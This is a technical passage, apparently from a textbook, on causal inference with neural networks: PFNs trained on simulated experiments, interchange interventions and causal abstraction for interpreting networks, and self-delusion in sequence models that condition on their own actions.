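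### Training on simulated experiments

Real experiments are scarce, but a computer can simulate millions. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, use them to train a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Like DCD-PFN in the previous section, it is a transformer that reads a whole dataset as its input and needs no further training on it. The "prior" is the distribution from which the simulator draws its systems. Each round of training has five steps:

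1. Draw an SCM with up to ten variables. Each mechanism takes a weighted sum of the parents, applies one of three simple functions (the square, tanh, or a function that replaces negative values with zero) and adds noise.
2. Run the SCM to produce an observational dataset of between 10 and 2,200 cases, each with a yes-or-no treatment, an outcome and other variables, the covariates.
3. Draw the noise for a new case and record its covariates as they would be without intervention. Then choose a treatment value, put it in place of the treatment's mechanism, and run the altered SCM with the same noise to get the outcome.
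4. Give the transformer the observational dataset, the new case's covariates and the chosen treatment. It outputs a distribution for the outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the simulated outcome.
5. Adjust the transformer's parameters by gradient descent and start again with another SCM.

The simulator therefore still carries out the do-operator by surgery, and the network only learns to predict the result. Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card. After training, a user supplies a real dataset and gets an answer from a single pass through the network, without having to specify a causal graph.

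Robertson and colleagues prove that this training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true interventional distribution and the predicted one. The average is over SCMs and datasets from the simulator. For a given dataset D and covariates c, the best possible prediction is therefore a weighted average:

q(y | do(x), c, D) = Σ P(M | D, c) P(y | do(x), c, M), over every SCM M in the prior

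Each SCM counts in proportion to its probability given the data. Robertson and colleagues point out that the result does not imply that the network can estimate every effect. The result would still hold if the simulated systems had hidden confounders.

The tests of Do-PFN used 100 simulated datasets for each of six small causal structures, which included an observed confounder, a mediator, the front-door and back-door cases, and a hidden confounder. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than a random forest and TabPFN, a leading PFN for ordinary prediction. It also beat a network trained on the same prior to predict observed outcomes, so the gain came from the simulated interventions and not just from the choice of prior. Its accuracy was close to that of models that had the true graph.

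However, the test datasets used the same three functions as the training data, so these results apply to systems that the prior describes well. Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions. For these, the reference answers came from a causal model fitted with a widely accepted graph, so the test measured agreement with that model.

### A prior without hidden confounders

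Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) prove in *CausalPFN* that, for almost every system drawn from the prior, the estimates converge to the true effects as the data grow if and only if the effects are identifiable throughout the prior. They therefore build a prior that satisfies this condition. Their simulator takes a table of real or artificial data and uses some columns as covariates and two others as each case's expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the covariates sets the probability of treatment, and the simulated dataset keeps only the outcome under the treatment received. Treatment depends only on the covariates and chance, so there is no hidden confounding.

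Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with Do-PFN on standard benchmarks, which combine real covariates with simulated outcomes. They also tested TabPFN by having it predict each person's outcome with and without treatment and taking the difference. The first figure in each cell is the root-mean-square error in the effect for people with given covariates, and the second is the relative error in the average effect.

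| Benchmark | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infant development) | 0.58, 0.20 | 6.07, 0.57 | 0.95, 0.21 |
| ACIC 2016 (data from a competition) | 0.92, 0.05 | 4.11, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.03 |
| Lalonde CPS (job training) | 8,960, 0.13 | 12,010, 0.87 | 9,450, 0.32 |
| Lalonde PSID (job training) | 14,400, 0.22 | 20,910, 0.92 | 18,700, 0.60 |

Do-PFN performs much worse here than in its own tests, but the benchmarks assume, as CausalPFN's prior does, that the covariates capture all the confounding. When that assumption holds, back-door adjustment needs only predictions, and TabPFN's results suggest that much of CausalPFN's accuracy comes from good prediction. If there is a hidden confounder, CausalPFN's estimates are not guaranteed to be valid.

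### Averaging over uncertain graphs

Assuming there are no hidden confounders doesn't determine the causal graph, and how to calculate an intervention's effect can depend on the graph. Calculating the effect of X on Y requires averaging over P(z) if Z is a confounder of X and Y, but over P(z | x) if Z is a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y.

Suppose an investigator has unlimited records of hypertension, treatment and survival but does not know how they are related. Without hidden confounders, a model with the three variables in any of the six possible causal orders can reproduce the records exactly:

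| Causal order | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) |
|---|---|
| Hypertension, treatment, survival | 0.25 |
| Treatment before survival, hypertension after treatment (two orders) | 0.741 |
| Survival before treatment (three orders) | 0.442 |

If the prior leaves all six orders equally probable, the average is 0.51, which none of the orders gives. Knowing that hypertension comes before treatment and that treatment comes before survival is enough to get the right answer, 0.25. Do-PFN cannot take such facts as input, but Use What You Know, a later PFN with a similarly broad prior, accepts partial information about which variables affect which.

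*Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer called MACE-TNP to do this averaging for continuous variables. The transformer outputs a mixture of normal distributions rather than a single number, so it can represent different predictions from different graphs. In the two-variable example from the previous section, the correct graph predicts that x₁ will average 0 under do(x₂=5), and the reversed graph predicts 2. If both graphs fit the data equally well, the mixture has a peak near each value, although its average is 1.

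A little experimental data can help greatly. If someone set x₂ to 5 and found x₁ at −0.5, that one result would be over two million times more probable under the correct graph. Dhir and colleagues found that just five interventional samples brought MACE-TNP's predictions closer to the truth when observational data could not determine the graph.

In three-variable systems where the data determined the graph, MACE-TNP handled confounders and mediators correctly, and its errors shrank as the sample grew. When Dhir and colleagues hid the confounder, the error levelled off above zero. On systems of 20 to 40 variables, MACE-TNP predicted interventions better than four other methods. On real protein measurements, it was about as good as the strongest competing method, with a loss of 999 compared with 1,001 and standard errors above 100.

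### What the prior adds to the data

These networks are all consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because each uses information besides the observational data. Interventional sum-product networks use experiments, CausalPFN assumes there is no hidden confounding, and Do-PFN makes assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. If effects are non-linear and noise is additive, usually only one direction of an arrow fits the data well, so a network trained on such systems can sometimes infer a direction that conditional independences do not determine. Robertson and colleagues suggest that similar patterns in the data explain why Do-PFN outperformed other methods even with a hidden confounder. These patterns are informative about a real system only if its mechanisms have the assumed form.

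Where the prior and the observational distribution together determine an effect, more data can settle it. Where they don't, *FADO* (2026) proves, under a regularity condition, that the average estimate converges to a prior-weighted average over the SCMs that fit the data. The treatment example with hypertension hidden is such a case, because the records leave open the proportion q of untreated patients who would have survived with the drug:

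P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.215 + 0.71q

Unless the prior links q to the observed shares, the distribution of q stays the same however many records there are. Three priors give very different answers:

- If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the estimate is 0.57, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.23 to 0.91.
- If confounding is probably weak, so that q lies somewhere between 0.64 and 0.84, the estimate is 0.74, and nothing outside 0.67 to 0.81 is possible.
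- If there is no hidden confounding, as in CausalPFN's prior, the estimate converges to 0.741 and the interval shrinks to nothing.

The true value is 0.25, so only the first prior gives an interval that contains it.

In tests with hidden confounders, the intervals Do-PFN predicted contained the simulated outcomes about as often as they should, averaged over simulated systems similar to those in training. This is evidence that the network represents its prior's uncertainty well, but it doesn't guarantee the same coverage for real drugs.

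### Training on both outcomes of each case

A simulator, unlike an experiment, can produce the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains PFNs to predict the two outcomes together. The network outputs a probability for every pair of outcomes on a grid, and the loss is the negative log probability of the simulated pair.

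This matters because the variance of an individual's treatment effect depends on the correlation ρ between the two outcomes:

variance of the effect = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Suppose both outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 among patients with the same covariates. If their correlation ρ is 0.9, the effect has a standard deviation of 4.5. Earlier PFNs treat the outcomes as independent by default, which gives a standard deviation of 14.1. Training on pairs can also make the average effect easier to learn, because noise that the two outcomes share cancels in their difference.

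On simulated systems, joint training reduced Do-PFN's error in the effect for given covariates by an average of 40 to 62 per cent. On the partly real benchmarks, where the simulated outcomes are independent, its typical relative error in the average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.31. CausalPFN did not benefit consistently, and its error on IHDP rose from 0.82 to 1.20 in a version retrained for the comparison. CausalPFN already learns expected outcomes without the random noise, so joint training has less to improve, and the joint version used a coarser grid to limit computation.

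Danisman and colleagues also tested the method on real twins, using one twin's outcome to predict the other's. Joint training reduced the squared error by 22 to 48 per cent compared with models that used a guessed value of ρ.

Still, data on single outcomes cannot determine ρ. In the earlier coin-toss trial, ρ is 1 if the drug affects nobody and −1 if it saves half the patients and kills the other half, and the trial's results fit both. The jointly trained network takes ρ from the simulated SCMs that fit the data. This worked well on Do-PFN's test structures. The two outcomes of a case share the same added noise there, so ρ was close to 1 wherever Danisman and colleagues could compute it. It is a separate assumption that a real drug works that way.

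### When the real system lies outside the prior

Even a mismatch in the shape of the mechanisms can make predictions worse. Dhir and colleagues trained one version of MACE-TNP on smooth random functions and another on mechanisms made from neural networks, then tested both on the second kind. The mismatched version had a loss of 608, worse than the best rival method's 588, while the matched version had a loss of 528. A version trained on both kinds had a loss of 531. Broadening the prior is thus a practical remedy when the broader prior includes the kind of mechanism being tested.

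The prior can also distort estimates even when there is no hidden confounder. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls this prior-induced confounding bias. For example, if treatment in the simulated systems rarely depends strongly on the covariates, a network may attribute too much of the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients to the treatment.

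The network's uncertainty estimates may be too low. Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN's intervals were far too narrow when the test systems came from outside its training family, for instance cubic functions after training on quadratic ones. They corrected this by widening the intervals until they covered enough of the outcomes in the observed data. In their tests, this made the intervals for the treatment effect either accurate or wider than necessary. But this correction uses only observed outcomes, so it cannot detect a hidden confounder.

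A better warning comes from testing the network on an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, such as one measured before treatment began. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three real randomised trials, where the correct effect on the earlier outcome is zero for everyone. On earnings before an unemployment-benefit experiment in Illinois, Do-PFN's mean squared error was 0.125, compared with 0.005 for CausalPFN and 0.002 for CausalFM, a set of PFNs with a separate prior for each identification strategy. A user can run the same test on observational data, where an apparent effect on the earlier outcome would indicate confounding or a poor fit. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a network that always predicted zero would also pass.

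Jung and colleagues therefore also used simulated systems to test whether estimates change when they should. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, the treatment effect stayed the same, but CausalPFN's estimates often changed. When they doubled the mediator's influence, the effect doubled, but Do-PFN's estimates tracked this change poorly. These tests require a known system, so a user would have to simulate data that resemble the real case.

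### Comparison with explicit surgery

The main advantage of these networks is that one training run can serve many datasets. Xia and colleagues' neural causal method requires training two new models for every effect and every dataset, whereas a PFN needs one pass. The initial training may take a lot of computation, though. CausalPFN's took up to a week on four data-centre processors and two more days on a newer one. Input size is another limit, because the network has to process the dataset each time. On samples of up to 64,000 rows from marketing trials, CausalPFN ranked first of five methods by average score, but it ranked last on the full tables, which had up to 2.5 million rows. Those tables were too large for it to process whole, so it had to select relevant rows for each group of queries.

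A PFN also gives the user no formula or graph to inspect. Robertson and colleagues think that Do-PFN may first work out the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment, but they leave testing this to future work. A user who disagrees with an estimate of 0.741 can't tell from the output whether the network treated hypertension as a mediator or ignored it.

One can keep the adjustment formula explicit and use a PFN only for the predictions it requires. Jung and colleagues' main test used the same 40 simulated systems in four settings, which made different variables visible. These were the confounder, a mediator, an instrument, and proxies for the confounder, respectively. Combining TabPFN with the appropriate formula gave the lowest error in every setting except the instrument one, where CausalFM was best. Do-PFN and CausalPFN had no input for specifying the role of each extra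 variable, which put them at a disadvantage in every setting but the first. For an investigator who knows those roles, the explicit formula is easier to check and, on this evidence, usually more accurate.

The advantage of explicit surgery is clearest for combinations of interventions that were not in the training data. In the three-variable chain, setting both x₁ and x₂ to 1 makes x₃ average 3, whereas adding the separate effects would give 9. An SCM with mechanisms fitted to the single experiments gives 3 without further training. An interventional sum-product network trained on the same experiments would receive a graph that was not in its training data, so it could fit all of that data and still return 9 or any other number.

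Do-PFN accepts only one binary treatment. MACE-TNP's design allows several interventions at once, and its simulator could easily generate training examples of them, since graph surgery works for any combination of variables. But 20 variables have more than a million possible sets of targets, so the network would have to train on a small fraction of them and generalise to the rest.

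## Interventions on the internal variables of a trained network

A network's predictions alone can't show whether it works out a causal structure internally, as Do-PFN may, because very different computations can give the same outputs. But an experimenter can also change the network's activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output, and observe the effects.

A trained network is itself an SCM. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

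H₁ = f₁(X)

H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X is the only exogenous variable, and the layers' functions are the mechanisms. To apply do(H₁=h), a program overwrites H₁ with h during a run, and the later layers compute from h. Most of the difficulties in earlier sections disappear because every mechanism is known and every variable can be observed, so effects don't have to be identified from data. Even counterfactuals are exact, because the experimenter knows the input and can run the network on it again with one activation changed.

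These effects, however, are facts about the network, not about the world. In a network that forecasts storms from barometer readings, overwriting the activation that carries the reading changes the forecast, although barometers don't cause storms. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) calls causal relations inside the network "within-model causality" and those in the world "behind-data causality". An effect on the output also doesn't show what an activation represents. If raising one unit's activation makes a storm forecast more likely, the unit might stand for low pressure, dark clouds or the season. Testing what it represents requires a hypothesis about which variable the unit stands for and what the network should do when that variable changes.

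### Swapping activations between inputs

Take the task of adding three numbers a, b and c. One hypothesis is that a network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Here are two networks with two hidden units each, both of which output h₁ + h₂:

- Network A computes h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c.
- Network B computes h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c.

Both networks are correct on every input, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. It runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, the source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the hypothesised model, taking S from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping h₁ in network A also gives 9 + 3 = 12. In network B, swapping h₁ gives 4 + 5 = 9, and swapping h₂ gives 1 + 12 = 13. So h₁ in network A behaves like S, but neither unit in network B does.

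Causal abstraction generalizes this relation. An alignment assigns each variable of the simple model to a set of units in the network, with a function that translates the units' values into the variable's values. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. This must hold for every input and every intervention the alignment covers.

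Large networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. This measure covers only activation values that some input produces, and the full definition requires more.

### Training a network to pass the test

The swap consists of ordinary network operations, so it can be used in training a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The investigator writes down a causal model and aligns its variables with chosen units in the network. Each training step draws a base input and a source input, makes the same swap in the causal model and the network, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's.

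A weight used before the swap can receive gradients from both the base run and the source run. Applying stop-gradient to the swapped activation would block the gradients from the source run.

The worked example in the 2022 paper is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1, where a positive number means true

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. The causal model has one variable that copies x₁, aligned with h₁, and another that copies x₂, aligned with h₂. With two variables to swap and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 interchange interventions, and the network fails six of them. For example, taking h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means false, although both copied values are 1. One gradient step on this case raises the weights 0.45 and 0.5 to about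 0.50 and 0.55, raises the constant from −1 to −0.95, and slightly changes the output weights. The network then passes all 32 interventions, up from 26 (81.25 per cent).

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The converse is false. In the example, the network passes every swap while its loss is still above zero. A zero loss on a sample of pairs guarantees nothing about the rest, and real tasks have far too many pairs to check them all. The guarantee also relates the network only to the causal model that the investigator chose, which may describe the world poorly. On three tasks involving images, navigation commands and sentence pairs, networks trained with this method generalised better than networks trained with the causal model's intermediate values as extra outputs, or on additional examples generated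 from the causal model.

### Learning where to intervene

For a network that has already been trained, the investigator has to find the units that carry a variable, and there may be none. A variable can be spread over many units, each of which also carries part of something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "x₁ and x₂":

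h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or false, where the causal model gives true. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping x₁ and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which is true. The network therefore encodes x₁ along a direction that involves both hidden units.

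Distributed alignment search finds such directions by gradient descent. It multiplies a layer's activations by a rotation matrix, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with the values they take on the source input, and rotates back. The loss compares the network's output with the causal model's, as in interchange intervention training, but gradient descent updates only the rotation, not the network's weights. Each swap is a soft intervention on the units, because their new values still depend partly on the base input.

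The main test used a network trained to output true if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false otherwise, as in (A, B, C, C). The hypothesis was that the network computes separately whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of units and 0.50 for guessing. These scores are for the swaps used to fit the rotation. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5.

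A variable can get a perfect score even when the layer holds only the inputs needed to compute it. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the search found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation then split that representation almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two parts, one for each word. So the layer held the two words, and the model had not yet computed the relation between them. The equality representation could not be split in this way.

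The investigator must choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search to learn this number, using a mask of values between 0 and 1 that blends source and base coordinates during training. The paper applies the method to Alpaca, a language model.

### Estimating many interventions from one gradient

An exact test of 10,000 activations takes 10,000 altered runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

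effect of the swap ≈ (source activation − base activation) × ∂output/∂activation

The program needs one run on each input and one backward pass from the base run. The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor series, so it replaces the curve of output against activation with its tangent at the base value. The formula is exact if the output is linear in the activation. Otherwise, the error for a small change grows with the curvature and the square of the change.

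Swaps are often large, which makes estimates based on the local slope inaccurate. If the output is h² and the swap moves h from 1 to 3, the estimate is the slope times the change, 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 8. Errors are worse where the function is nearly flat. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) has a slope of 0.0003 at h = 8, so the estimated effect of a swap from 8 to 0 is −0.003, but the output falls by 0.5. An activation that fully determines the output can thus appear irrelevant. Adding up estimates for several activations also ignores interactions between them, as with the two-key safe.

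Averaging the gradient along the straight line from the base value to the source value removes the error for a single swap. In the h² example, the average slope is 4, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. Geiger and colleagues mention integrated gradients, which averages in this way, as a method for measuring a neuron's causal effect. It needs gradients at many points along the line, so it saves less computation than the one-step estimate. The one-step estimate is useful for choosing which activations to test with exact interventions, though it may miss activations in flat regions.

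### Editing a belief about a hidden cause

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether small transformers hold probabilities about hidden variables, and whether editing those probabilities changes the predictions correctly.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. In each group, a cause X is plus or minus with equal probability, and each of two effects, Y₁ and Y₂, matches X with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order, so the network sometimes has to infer the cause from its effects. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols and a p of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In one context, each network was never trained to predict the cause after both effects had appeared, to test whether it could transfer the inference from the other contexts.

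With p = 0.8, one plus effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that X is plus, two give 16 to 1, and a plus and a minus cancel out. In log-odds, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that encodes whether the evidence favours plus or minus, but not how strongly. The strength comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. That size is smaller after two agreeing effects than after one, so the same signal produces larger log-odds. In the held-out context, the size shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, and the networks' predictions were underconfident.

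The intervention adds a multiple of this belief signal after the first symbol and reads off two predictions, one for X and one for the other effect. Bayes' rule links them:

2P(Y₂=plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(X=plus) − 1)

For p = 0.8, an edit that raises the probability of a plus cause from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise the probability of a plus effect from 0.68 to 0.76. Across all 135 combinations of network and context, the two predictions changed together approximately as the formula requires, with the smallest errors when p was 0.9. This is better evidence than an effect on X alone, because we would not expect a direction that merely made the plus symbol for X more likely to change the prediction for Y₂ by the right amount.

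The edit doesn't show that the networks represent X as a cause. The data would fit a chain Y₁ → X → Y₂ equally well, and Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that X's exact causal role can't be recovered here. Observing X and setting it also have the same effect on Y₂ in this system, so the edit can't show whether a network distinguishes the two.

### Separate beliefs about two agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, used sequences produced by two agents, each taking the other's output as input. One agent had three hidden memory states and the other had two. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each possible state. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the observer's beliefs about the two agents start independent, they stay independent, because the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. The observer can then store two separate beliefs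 in 5 dimensions instead of a joint belief in 11.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the sequences. A linear formula could recover both beliefs from the last layer's activations almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). To find out whether the network uses these beliefs, they fitted a formula from beliefs to activations. They then used it to calculate how the activations should change if the belief about one agent were replaced with that from another sequence, and changed them by that amount. The target was the ideal observer's prediction with only that belief changed. Averaged over five training runs, the edits closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the target. The average leaves out edits that would hardly have changed the ideal prediction.

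Partial edits also worked. When an edit moved the belief halfway from its old value to the replacement, the network's output was 16 to 56 times closer to the correct halfway prediction than to the nearer of the two endpoints. Many of these halfway beliefs never occur in real sequences, which suggests that the network has learned a continuous relation between beliefs and predictions.

Inverting the formula that recovered beliefs from the activations did not reliably edit those beliefs, apparently because the formula sometimes picked up minor directions that reflect a belief but have little influence on the output. The method also failed for one type of agent. In two systems that included this type, edits closed 69 to 90 per cent of the gap between the prediction and its target in three cases, but in the fourth the edit moved the prediction farther from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues do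 not yet have an explanation.

The number of dimensions saved by using separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of agents. For five three-state agents that pass messages round a ring, the joint belief has 59,048 dimensions and the separate beliefs have 40. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations differed by at most one from the number for separate beliefs. Hiding one agent's output breaks the independence. In another pair of agents, this raised the number of dimensions the ideal observer needed from 8 to about 22, and the number the networks needed from 16 to about 27 on average, even though both were predicting less information.

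Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two interacting agents, and a network might use any such description that is compact. Separate beliefs are therefore not evidence that the data came from two real agents.

### When other components compensate

Disabling a component sometimes has little effect because other components compensate. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so might encourage a network to develop backups.

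Setting a unit to 0 can understate its contribution when another unit compensates. Suppose a network's output is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is normally 6 and h₂ = max(0, 5 − h₁) is a backup. Normally, h₂ is 0 and the output is 6. Setting h₁ to 0 raises h₂ to 5, so the output falls only to 5. An experimenter might conclude that h₁ contributes 1, although it normally supplies the whole output.

The do-operator correctly gives a total effect of −1, because it leaves the mechanism of h₂ in place and the backup responds as it would to any other low value of h₁. Measuring the direct effect of h₁ requires a second intervention that holds h₂ at 0, and the output then falls by 6. The gradient estimate is also −6, because the backup is inactive at the base value and has zero slope there. The estimate happens to match the direct effect here, but it is badly wrong about the total effect.

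If intervening on a component has only a small effect, the component may still be important, because another component may compensate for the change. Experimenters who suspect such a backup have to intervene on several components together, which takes a lot of computation in a large network because there are so many combinations.

### Activations that no input produces

Each value in an interchange intervention comes from a real run, but no single input may produce all of the values together. In the network trained on swaps above, no input gives h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5. The belief edits have the same problem, because they combine a belief about one agent from one sequence with a belief about the other agent from a second sequence, and these two beliefs may never occur together.

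Intervening on an internal variable can activate parts of a network that no real input activates. Suppose that (h₁, h₂) is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the output is h₁ + 10 × max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The second term is zero on every real input. Setting h₁ = 1 in the second state makes the output 11, which is exact but depends on a path that the network never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about edits that push activations away from their normal range.

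Because the network's mechanisms are known, its response to an unusual state can be computed rather than extrapolated. But explaining the network's ordinary behaviour requires edits that resemble ordinary states. This is another form of the positivity problem, since the response to an unusual state is well defined but may be irrelevant to the cases of interest. Experimenters can at least vary the size of the edits and report whether the conclusion holds. The partial belief edits are a reassuring example, since the network's predictions followed the ideal observer's across the whole range of edits.

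### Matching any network to any algorithm

The most serious objection concerns the search for an alignment. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the translation between activations and variables to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

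The reason is that the translation can compute the algorithm's answer itself. If each input produces a different pattern of activations, the translation can act as a lookup table. It can identify the base and the source from their activations, look up the algorithm's answer for that swap, and output an activation that makes the later layers produce that answer. This is the circularity described earlier, in which an action counts as do(x) whenever its result fits.

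The experiments show that gradient descent can find such translations. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear translations on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on the swaps reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

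Restricting the search to rotations removes much of this freedom. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start of training, whereas the rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress. In a similar check on the equality task, Geiger and colleagues had found that their rotation search did no better than chance in small random networks, although it did better once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

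But the restriction is justified only if networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do so. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations, such as rotations, can join unrelated features into a direction that imitates the hypothesised variable, and that more flexible translations make this more likely. In one example, the subject's gender ends up controlling whether the verb is singular or plural.

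Testing on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation failed, as a lookup table would. It did generalise to unseen inputs in their other tests, so the new material has to differ from the training data in a relevant way. Rival algorithms also need testing, since several can match the same network, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines.

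The objection applies less to the belief edits. Ehrlich and colleagues fitted their directions to the activations by linear regression and never trained them to produce the desired outputs, so the translation could not have learned the answers. They could do this because they knew the ideal beliefs in advance, which nobody does for a large language model.

### How certain an accuracy score is

An accuracy of 0.95 on a few hundred swaps is an estimate. Researchers often watch the score during testing and stop when the result looks clear, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee's framework addresses this problem in three ways.

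First, the investigator states which inputs and interventions the score averages over. A test on a digit classifier shows that this choice matters a great deal. Asiaee simplified the classifier by several methods, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then made the same random swaps in the original and simplified networks and counted how often their predictions agreed.

| Simplification | Agreement, half the units swapped | Agreement, a tenth swapped | Swaps needed to certify 0.90 in the second case |
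|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Replace units with linear functions of others | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

The same simplified network is an excellent or a poor account of the original depending on how severe the interventions are.

Second, the framework replaces the confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with say 95 per cent probability, all contain the true value. The investigator can therefore check after every swap and stop at any time. One version works like a gambler betting against each possible value of the average score. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method rejects any value for which this happens. The intervals shrink quickly when scores vary little. A simpler method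 that ignores the variation would have required 1,141 swaps instead of the 64 in the table.

Third, an investigator can concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, perhaps chosen by gradient, and still estimate the original average. To do this, the investigator weights each result by the swap's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used. Concentrating on likely failures finds them sooner but may slow certification, which took 131 swaps instead of 64 in one case.

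Asiaee studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and tested sets of attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task of naming the recipient. Asiaee ran the model on an altered sentence and restored the chosen heads' activations from the original. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2 per cent of the original behaviour on average, and 357 runs were enough to certify recovery of at least 95 per cent. Three heads recovered 96.4 per cent, so most of the others added little to this score.

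The certificate covers only sampling error. Asiaee separates estimating a score from determining whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure, and the framework addresses estimation. Given enough swaps, the framework would also certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained from random networks.

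## Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. To make it write or act, a program draws an item from the prediction, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The model then conditions on its own output as it would on an item from the training data. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leads to false inferences if the people who produced the training data acted on information that the model lacks. The paper calls this error self-delusion, which Ortega and Daniel Braun first described in 2010.

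### A prize in one of two boxes

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The training data record which box the expert opened (A) and what was inside (O), but not the prize's location (Θ), which is a hidden common cause of both.

The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize.

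Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and conditions on that choice:

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to winning the prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2, but it wins only half the time. Its choice did not depend on where the prize was, so the correct calculation uses do(A=1), which removes the factor for the expert's choice. The probability that the prize is in box 1, and therefore that the model wins, stays at 1/2.

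For any action a and observation o, the two calculations are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

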